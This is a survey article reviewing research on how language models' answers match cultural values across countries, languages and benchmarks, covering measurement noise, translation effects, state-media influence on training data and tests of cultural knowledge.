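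Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had the same problem with India, which appeared to be the best match of 20 countries only because it lies near the middle. After they corrected for this, the United States was the best match by a wide margin. All ten of their models, half American and half Chinese, matched the United States better than China. Their prompts named a country, so this is evidence about role-play more than about default answers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested one model's moral judgments in several languages and also found the best match with WEIRD countries.

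Asking a model for percentages has its own drawback, because percentages must describe some population and the model has to assume one if the prompt doesn't specify which. Liu and colleagues' scores may therefore show which population a model assumes, which isn't necessarily the one whose views it would express in conversation.

### Differences within countries

None of this shows which people in a country the model resembles. Researchers had hardly studied that question outside the United States before Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026). *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. Researchers have tested language models on this survey less often than on the WVS, so a model is less likely to have memorised it.

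They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and kept the most common reply. For each person p, model m and question q with R possible answers, the score is

A = 1 − |answer of p − answer of m| / R

Averaging over the questions gives one score for each person-model pair. Scoring individuals lets the researchers group them afterwards by anything the survey recorded.

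The largest gap was between countries. Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a difference of 0.09, a little under half a step on a question with five answers. Protestants scored 0.05 above the least-matched religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who felt financially comfortable scored almost 0.04 above those who found it hardest to get by, and scores also rose with education. Women scored about 0.01 above men. Some results had no simple explanation. People in the countryside matched better than people in big cities, and people who spent either the least or the most time online matched well.

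The gaps between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same social make-up. This suggests that Sweden doesn't score higher than Bulgaria just because more Swedes are well educated and comfortably off. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Country and 15 personal traits together explained between 28% and 43%. On 21 questions about personal values, rather than opinions on public matters, country explained much less for most of the models.

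These scores are more useful for comparing groups than for ranking models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, where an answer is never very far from anyone's. The main analysis left out eight questions, many of them controversial, that at least one model refused to answer, so it may understate the gaps on the most divisive subjects.

### How steady are the answers?

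All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are fairly steady. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption, which they called stability, along with two others. Extrapolability means that matching a culture on some issues predicts matching it on the rest. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make the model answer like people from a given culture.

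To test stability, the researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, yet the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also had models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. When the prompt asked for reasons before the rating, the preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

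To test extrapolability, they used six cultural dimensions devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They sorted countries into clusters using some of the dimensions and compared these with clusters based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was hardly better than chance. This was equally true of the human data, so the problem comes from drawing broad conclusions from a few questions and is not specific to language models. The GPT results on the map fit this pattern, since all five models leaned the same way on one axis and scattered on the other.

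The models did worst on steerability. When they answered for a named country, their answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompt with software reduced this to 1.9 times. Part of that gap may come from comparing a model's one definite reply with GlobalOpinionQA's aggregate answers for each country, since averages of thousands of people cluster near the middle of a scale. A single real Russian would probably also be far from the Russian average.

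How researchers draw replies from a model also affects the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 WVS questions to four small models, either taking the most probable text each time or sampling many replies at random. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its replies, its average squared distance from American answers was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he took only the most probable text, the distance rose to 0.188. Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in his comparison, are 0.069 apart. The same model's answers therefore looked either Western or unlike any country's, depending on a setting that many papers mention only in passing. Tao and colleagues used the riskier method, since a temperature of zero also selects the most probable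 text.

### Noise and signal on the map

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the most direct check on the map. It repeated the study with twelve models and the 88 countries that had complete data, and measured how much each model's answers varied for reasons unrelated to culture. The models came from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Most were small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only recent commercial one.

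They asked every question under 30 prompts, combining ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Separately, they ran one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds. From this they computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers over the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question, in other words how much the models differ from one another. Above 1, the model's own wobble exceeds the typical difference between models.

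| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Questions with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
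| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 9 |

Under the neutral tone, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half. They also all lie beyond the average country, which the rescaling formula puts at 0.38 on that axis, though Gemma2-2B does so by only half a unit. On the other axis, the models vary widely. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from one family and were given the same test, lie about three units apart.

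Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable data (42%) and was more than twice the signal in 14. Abortion had the highest median ratio, 1.38, and the qualities children should learn had the lowest. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad compare the larger shift to the distance between countries. They fitted their axes to country averages, while Tao and colleagues fitted those of the earlier map to individuals. The units are therefore not quite the same, and the 2.41 shift should not be compared directly with GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan.

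The researchers gave two models no position because they refused too often. Llama3.1-8B would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Replacing the missing answers with the midpoint of the scale would have made the models look perfectly consistent on those questions. Refusal may become a bigger obstacle. In the European study, where the prompts did not require a bare number, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 21% of the time and GPT-5.2 12% of the time, against 1% for DeepSeek V4. Cautious models tend not to answer the contested questions, which separate countries most clearly.

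### What the ratio can and cannot rule out

The ratio's weakness is its denominator, the "signal", which is the spread between models. The ratio therefore rises when models resemble one another more. Suppose each model's answers on abortion vary by one point on the ten-point scale. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of two points, the ratio is 0.5. If later versions agree more closely and the standard deviation falls to half a point, the ratio rises to 2, although no model has become less consistent. And if all of them answer around nine, they are still easy to distinguish from a country where the average is two.

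A high ratio therefore means that the question cannot reliably distinguish one model from another, but it is not evidence that the question fails to distinguish models from Jordanians. To test that, it would be natural to divide by the spread between countries instead.

The numerator also tends to overstate the noise, because adding the two kinds assumes the worst case. If each were 0.6 of the signal, the sum would be 1.2, but independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.85. OpenAI's models also ran at their normal random settings during the rewording test, so their σ_prompt already includes some of the noise that σ_seed measures. For Claude, the numerator understates the noise, since σ_seed was zero only because Anthropic's interface offers no seed to vary. The ratio also describes a single run of the questionnaire, whereas averaging ten independent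 wordings would cut random error by a factor of about three. Tao and colleagues averaged ten, but their openings were so similar that they hardly count as independent, and all had the same neutral tone.

A low ratio doesn't rule out problems either. On homosexuality, the median ratio was only 0.57, partly because GPT-4o and several other models always chose the top of the scale. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings, though the difference was usually small.

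The general Western lean holds up under these checks. It appears with ten questions and with 262, and whether researchers use single answers, probabilities or stated percentages. It appears in models from several countries, and a version of it appears in the European study, which used a different survey. The models nearly always err in the same direction, which random noise would not produce. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, the friendly and combative tones on average moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values. The remaining doubt is whether the tests share a bias in method, since most of them used English prompts.

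Survey comparisons do not reliably establish a single model's precise position. GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 from Finland was measured with one set of prompts at one temperature, and it does not show that the model has Finnish values or is more Finnish than GPT-4. Rankings of models based on small differences in score are unreliable for the same reason. A developer who wants to show that a new version has moved closer to Egypt would need to repeat the test with different wordings, tones and random seeds, and show that the movement is larger than the variation between those runs.

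### Averages that hide disagreement

A model could consistently match a country's average answers and still represent the country poorly. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used cultural consensus analysis, a method from anthropology, to compare agreement among people with agreement among models. They used WVS data on twelve subject areas from ten countries. For each country, they asked ten models to answer under six prompts and treated the 60 sets of answers as a small population.

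The method correlates each respondent's answers with every other respondent's. If a single shared pattern accounts for most of these correlations, the group has a strong consensus, and respondents who follow the pattern closely get more weight in determining the consensus answer. Pothugunta and Lalor then compared the models' consensus with the human one in content and strength.

On religious values, the models matched the human consensus answer on every question in the five more ethnically mixed countries and on 80% of questions in the five more uniform ones, but they agreed with one another more than people did. They also agreed too much on science and technology, where they matched the human answer on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness in the more uniform countries, they agreed with one another less than people did.

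The prompts named the country, so these are not purely default answers. Ten models with six prompts each are also an unusual population. The errors still matter, and a comparison of averages would not show them.

A person's answers to different questions are also correlated. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations across repeated runs of a model and across real respondents. The Mistral setup that came close to the American averages had a distance of 1.62 on this measure, while no two countries were more than 0.95 apart. Its answers were too strongly correlated, so a researcher who used it to simulate American voters would get plausible totals even though the individual simulated voters were unrealistic.

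### From a ticked box to advice

The questionnaires usually force the model to choose, which can create the opinion being measured. An earlier study asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another, and reported that it valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for eleven countries on two scales. GPT-4o again preferred some nationalities on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

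The forced answers may well still reveal a slight tilt that would matter if a program had to choose. But in ordinary conversation, a chatbot can stay neutral. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable and let it write freely, it picked "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgments. Around 31% of both Americans and Russians call such sex unacceptable, while the model gave that option less than 1%. Measured as a survey response, its answer was far from both countries' answers, but a user would have seen the model politely decline to take sides.

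There is at least some evidence that people's survey answers are related to their behaviour. Atari and colleagues cite research in which WVS data predict corruption, electoral fraud and the size of the shadow economy. These studies offer no comparable evidence linking a model's answers to the help it gives, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming such a link. Suppose a woman in Amman asks whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. A model that rates respect for authority as a bad thing might still ask what her parents fear and how much their approval means to her. Another might answer "don't mind" to the survey question and then advise her as though the decision affected only her.

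## Experiments that change the language of the question

Most survey comparisons used English prompts, so they don't show whether a Chilean who writes in Spanish would get different answers. Researchers test this by asking one model the same question in several languages, still without naming a country, and keeping the instructions, answer options and settings as alike as translation allows. If the answers differ across languages by more than the model's answers normally vary, either the language or the translation caused the change.

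*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) sets out two rival predictions. A model could behave like a polyglot with one set of opinions in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual speakers whose opinions differ. Pretraining gives some reason to expect the multitude, since a model learns Norwegian largely from text that Norwegians wrote. Post-training makes the polyglot more likely, because developers shape one assistant for everybody.

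A model can answer differently in different languages without representing the people who speak them. Changing the language, like naming a country in the prompt, has to bring the answers closer to those of the people it is meant to represent. For example, a model's answers in Chinese should match those of Chinese respondents better than its answers in English do, and the improvement should be larger for China than for other countries.

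### Some opinions change and others don't

Labat and colleagues took their questions from the 2017 European Values Study, which human translators had already put into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each of 24 questions with a five-point scale, they generated 5,760 prompts, one for each combination of the eight languages, the 120 possible orders of the answers, two kinds of label and three ways of ending the prompt. They first tried ten of the questions on more than thirty open models. Only seven models gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, which is twice the rate expected from random guessing.

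One question was whether children have a duty to look after ailing parents. The table gives the number of languages in which each model's most common answer was to agree, stay neutral or disagree.

| Model | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
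| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 3 | 3 |

On other questions, the same models answered consistently across languages. In all eight languages, all seven models rejected favouring men over women for jobs. They also agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents, except for one neutral answer among the 56 combinations of model and language.

The team measured the effect of language by calculating *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, the mutual information would be one bit, because knowing the language would remove all the uncertainty. Mutual information averaged 0.43 bits on parental care, about a third of the total uncertainty, and was 0.12 bits on jobs for men. After the team adjusted for the number of variants, language had a larger effect than answer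 order in all seven models.

Labat and colleagues suspect that post-training explains the pattern. Developers train assistants to avoid harm, which includes discrimination and environmental damage but has little to do with children's duties or the value of work. The experiment did not test this explanation or compare the models' answers with those of the survey respondents. A model that gives Russians and Norwegians the same answer about same-sex parents is consistent, but it must be misrepresenting at least one of them, because opinion differs widely between the two countries.

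Newer commercial models can be very consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50% for Mistral. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though the Romansh figure is less reliable because it refused 42% of the questions in that language. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, a divide known as the *Röstigraben*, but GPT-5.4 voted yes 48% of the time in both languages.

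### Do the answers move towards the speakers?

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The questions came from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's values survey. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that the experiment collected 332,640 responses and that first-language speakers corrected the translations by hand.

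Both the language and the instruction changed the answers and moved them somewhat towards those of the matching country, but the instruction helped more. Combining the two, for example by asking in Japanese for a Japanese perspective, worked no better than giving the cultural instruction in English. The models could apparently use what they had learned about a culture's values just as well in English. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* likewise found that naming a country often shifted answers substantially from a language-only baseline, so the language had not already conveyed the country.

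Under every prompt, the models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study stayed closest to the same few countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance, and models from different places behaved much alike. Asking in English therefore does not fully explain the Western lean in the earlier comparisons, although "Western" is an imperfect name for a lean that includes Japan.

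Vicario and colleagues looked at more countries but only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it 13 questions on whether acts such as divorce, political violence or cheating on taxes are ever justifiable, using the official questionnaires in the languages the interviewers had used. The model answered each question ten times per language. For a country with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each, so English answers made up 55% of Nigeria's score, Hausa 28%, Yoruba 14% and Igbo 3%.

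The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but these differences did not match those between countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. It condemned bribery and tax evasion in almost every language, and more strongly than people do. People in nearly all countries reject political violence, but the model's answers ranged from rejection to the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model is sensitive to how severe an act the phrase for political violence implies, which could differ between languages even if values do not.

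Changing the language of a prompt can even move a model's answers away from those of the language's speakers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked professionals in the United States, Germany and Spain whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Among medical professionals, 57% of Americans favoured adapting, compared with 47% of Spaniards and 35% of Germans. The researchers then gave the survey to language models in the three languages, with instructions to answer as a professional from one of the countries. English prompts moved the models towards consistency and German prompts towards adaptation, the reverse of the human pattern.

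### Political writing in sixteen languages

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) instead had 11 models write news articles, editorials and reports in response to prompts in 16 languages, on 14 topics including democracy, immigration and public transport. For each topic and prompt language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the favourable passages from the hostile ones. They then used it to score the neutral passages. The average score, called the *neutral point*, indicates which side the supposedly balanced writing leans towards.

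The neutral point moved with the language on every topic. On democracy, the models' neutral writing leaned most favourable in Arabic and most hostile in Japanese. On public transport, Chinese and Portuguese were far apart, and their order was the same in all 11 models. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Arabic was more favourable than average on democracy and immigration but slightly less favourable than average on education and religion, so a developer could not fix the problem with one correction per language.

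Amayuelas and colleagues report that language accounts for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic variation is only 12% of all the variation between passages, and the other 88% arises among the ten differently worded requests for the same combination. Language therefore explains about 7% of the total. The wording of the request affects a single article far more than the language does, but over thousands of articles the effect of wording largely averages out and the effect of language remains.

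The team also tested whether the gaps follow human values. They found related WVS questions for 11 of the topics, averaged each country's answers, and combined the countries into one score per language, weighted by number of native speakers. None of the 11 correlations between these scores and the neutral points was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 16 languages, even a single correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and testing 11 at once raises that threshold. The two quantities also measure different things. The WVS score for crime averages 23 questions, on topics as different as tax evasion and the death penalty, while the models wrote about "security measures". Each model's own favourable and hostile passages also define the scale, so a change in those passages can shift the neutral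 point even if the neutral passages stay the same. The test does rule out the very close fit between the gaps and the survey scores that we would expect if a model writing in a language simply reflected its speakers' views.

### Language or translation?

All these designs rely on translation, which can change the meaning of a question. A word such as "duty" can sound stern in one language and ordinary in another, and some languages have no exact equivalent of "strongly agree". Official survey translations help because the model gets the same wording as the people surveyed in that country, so a gap between their answers and the model's is not due to a different questionnaire. But when a model's answers differ between two languages, the wording may still be the cause.

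Amayuelas and colleagues used one set of phrases translated by Claude Opus 4.7. An automated check flagged 29 of 225 words such as "supporting" and "opposing" as possibly having the wrong polarity. All 11 models received the same phrases, so a bad translation could produce the same false shift in every model. As a partial test, the researchers swapped near-synonyms within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, more than half the 0.28 units from changing the language and more than the 0.09 from changing the model.

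Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the two models swapped relative positions between English and Spanish or French, though some of these pairs had nearly equal scores. The researchers also repeated the test with independent machine translations in place of the official Spanish and French versions. The broad pattern survived, but particular shifts changed in size and a few changed direction.

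The choice of test matters as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of value judgments, gave eleven models the same questions in translation. Answers shifted between languages far more than they varied randomly between runs, but the ranking of the models mostly held. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a comparison of six models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites, which found negligible overall differences between five Western European languages. Those models had first passed a screening for robust answers, and models that answer consistently when questions are reworded are likely to vary less between languages too.

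It is reasonable to believe that the language of a question affects a model's answers but to doubt any specific claim, such as that a model is more conservative in French. Supporting such a claim would require at least two independent translations of the questions, with several wordings in each.

A large shift in a model's answers does not by itself show that they match people better. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin in which changing the prompt's language scattered models about two and a half times as widely on the Political Compass as assigning them a nationality did. The study measured only how far the answers moved, so it does not contradict Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. It also relied on machine translation, which may account for some of the scatter.

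### The influence of a state-controlled press

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the clearest account of why the language of a question changes a model's answer. It combines six studies to argue that governments influence models by controlling the press that supplies the training text.

The researchers first examined CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, overlapped with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, roughly 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Companies might filter such material out of their training data, so the researchers also gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed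 3–10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text.

The researchers then continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama-2-13b, on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the model called China an autocracy before the extra training and a democracy afterwards. The team cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than documents it saw early on. The experiment therefore shows that such text can shift answers, but not how much it shifted those of any commercial model.

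Commercial models do show the expected difference when asked about China's leaders and institutions. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The result held for questions from real users, and the same pattern appeared for Russia and North Korea.

Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries in which one language dominates. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers became to its government when the questions were in its language instead of English. In countries with a free press there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. This comparison shows only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ in other ways, including how much text exists in their languages, but the Chinese experiment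 makes the press a more plausible cause. The published article tested models that are now old, but Good Authority reports that the findings held when the team repeated the analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5.

The text that shifted the model's answers came from officials and is not a sample of what people in China think. Many people there do speak well of their government, but the study measured how favourable the answers were and did not compare them with Chinese public opinion, so it can't show whether the shift is cultural alignment. Where people can't publish criticism, a model that learns faithfully from text in their language will underrepresent critics, and adding more of the same text would not help.

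### Poorer answers in some languages

A change of language can also make a model's answers worse. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real conversations, and removed anything that hinted at a culture. Five small to medium-sized open models answered each request ten times in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. Another model scored the answers out of five.

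All five models did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in the other three languages. To check whether the model grading the answers was simply biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers scored lower mainly because of their content.

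They also translated all the answers into English and had the grading model assign each one to one of six cultures. It mostly picked the culture associated with the original language. However, the grader had to choose a culture, and a passing mention of rupees might be enough for it to label an answer "Indian". Such local detail could help a user in Delhi, but it is little evidence that the advice fits that user's values, and a Hindi speaker in London might find it useless.

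The drop in quality does not affect every model. *HealMed* (2026) graded ten models on open-ended medical questions. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 points in languages with plenty of digital text and 4.35 in low-resource languages, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 3.93 in both. The other eight models, all non-proprietary, did worse in low-resource languages. Average scores across models were 0.94 points lower in Swahili than in English and 1.26 points lower in Zulu, mostly because of problems with the language itself. The best commercial models may well have closed most of this gap in medicine, but people who depend on free or locally run models have not benefited.

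Poor performance in a language also makes a model's values harder to study. A model with weak Zulu will answer questions in Zulu more erratically, and a researcher who sees only the averages could mistake the effects of poor language ability for a Zulu outlook.

### One language, many countries

Even a model that learned each language's outlook perfectly would represent countries badly. Vicario and colleagues list the languages used in the WVS and EVS interviews. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve of the places surveyed, from Mexico to Uruguay, and only Arabic in seven, from Morocco to Iraq. This method gives the model one Spanish score per question, so Guatemala and Uruguay get the same moral scores, although Guatemala is among the most religious countries in the Americas and Uruguay among the most secular. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so the model's "Kenyan" answers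 are mostly the same as its Australian ones.

Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing languages that belong largely to one country. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) did so with Indonesian, Burmese, Amharic, Hausa and others, because text in a shared language such as Spanish may carry very different values. This makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out Arabic, English and Spanish, where language reveals least about the user. The match between language and country is also imperfect, since only 28% of the Nigerian interviews were in Hausa.

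When a model has no other information about a user, the language of the question is some evidence of the user's country. A question in Icelandic almost certainly comes from someone from Iceland, but one in Spanish could come from any of some twenty countries. Relying too heavily on language can cause serious errors. In Ukraine, 46% of the interviews were in Russian. The findings of Waight and colleagues suggest that a Ukrainian who asks in Russian about the government in Moscow will tend to get an answer more favorable to that government than the same model would give in English.

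## Tests of cultural knowledge, local norms and default examples

A model may correctly guess that a user lives in Morocco and still know little about life there. Researchers test for this local knowledge with questions whose answers vary by place, but their tests measure at least three separate abilities.

These tests cover three abilities. The first is knowing facts about a culture. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asks what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues. The second is judging what is acceptable in a particular situation. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) describes a dinner guest who empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. In Egypt this is a mistake, because guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. The third is choosing whose culture to mention when the question doesn't say.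 *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked models what values shape family life and told them to pick the place themselves. No single choice is wrong, but hundreds of answers together show which countries a model favours.

### Everyday facts

For CulturalBench, people described customs from their own lives, an AI helper turned each custom into a question with four options, and the same people revised the question to make it harder for a model. Five people who had grown up in the place then checked each question. The team kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, all in English.

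OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, got 89.6% of the multiple-choice questions right, and people got 92.4%. But some multiple-choice questions can be answered correctly by guessing. A simple program that wasn't given the question, and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name, scored 40%. Chiu and colleagues therefore also had models judge each option true or false, and gave credit only when all four judgments were right. On this version o1 scored about 61%. Some of the drop comes from the stricter scoring, since a model that gets each judgment right 89% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only 63% of the time.

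The models did especially badly on questions with several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people use every day (chopsticks, but also spoons). They averaged 20.9% on these and 49.6% on questions with one right answer, while people's scores on the two types differed by 6.1 points. The models averaged 57.9% on questions about North America and 37.8% on questions about the Middle East and West Asia.

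*BLEnD* (2024) has both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The short-answer questions are harder because a model has to produce the answer itself. Native speakers wrote questions about food, work, family and holidays (for example, when people usually have dinner), and at least five locals answered each one in their own words, without AI or search engines. The original covered 13 languages in 16 countries and regions, and *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 pairs of language and place for a research competition. The table gives some of GPT-4.1's scores on the new short-answer questions.

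| Place and language | Correct in the local language (%) | Correct in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

GPT-4.1 evidently contained more information about Irish life than it could express in Irish. But language doesn't explain all the differences in scores. In Tamil, the model scored 65.2% on questions about Singapore and only 38.6% on questions about Sri Lanka. An answer also had to match one of the recorded answers almost word for word, so an unusual spelling could lose a point. Small differences between languages are therefore unreliable, but Morocco had the lowest score of any place in English too.

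*Global PIQA* (2025) provides the newest scores. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote its questions about everyday life in their own languages. One part has 100 two-option questions for each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them depend on local foods, customs or traditions. The other part has 103 culturally neutral, four-option questions, which the team translated into 131 varieties. If a model does well on the translated questions but badly on the local ones, it probably lacks cultural knowledge rather than language ability.

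Some commercial models, from a group that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over 90% on both the translated and the local questions. In Lingala, which people speak in the two Congos, the best scores were 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. The gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores, because the local questions have only two options and are easier to guess. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know 89% of the translated answers to score 92%, but only 44% of the local answers to score 72%. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model scored 33% on the translated questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the obstacle there is the language itself. With 100 local questions per language, each local score has a margin of error of up to ten points.

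Open models lag further behind. The best one tested, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages.

### Judging what is acceptable

Rao and colleagues took etiquette rules for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and used GPT-4 Turbo to turn them into 2,633 short scenes that don't name a country. The model being tested has to label the behaviour in each scene as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. Along with the scene, it gets either the exact rule, or the country and a broad value such as respect for the host, or only the country.

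Even when given the rule, the best models of 2024 scored below 82%, while people scored over 95%. When given only the country and a value, the models scored below 60% and people above 90%, though that human figure comes from a small check on 36 scenes from India, China and South Korea. Some of the models' errors are debatable. In a Mexican scene, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The expected answer is "neutral", because the supplied rule is about complimenting food, so a model that calls Alex's behaviour acceptable gets no credit.

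A newer study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), tested models on degrees of approval instead of right and wrong answers. It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating.

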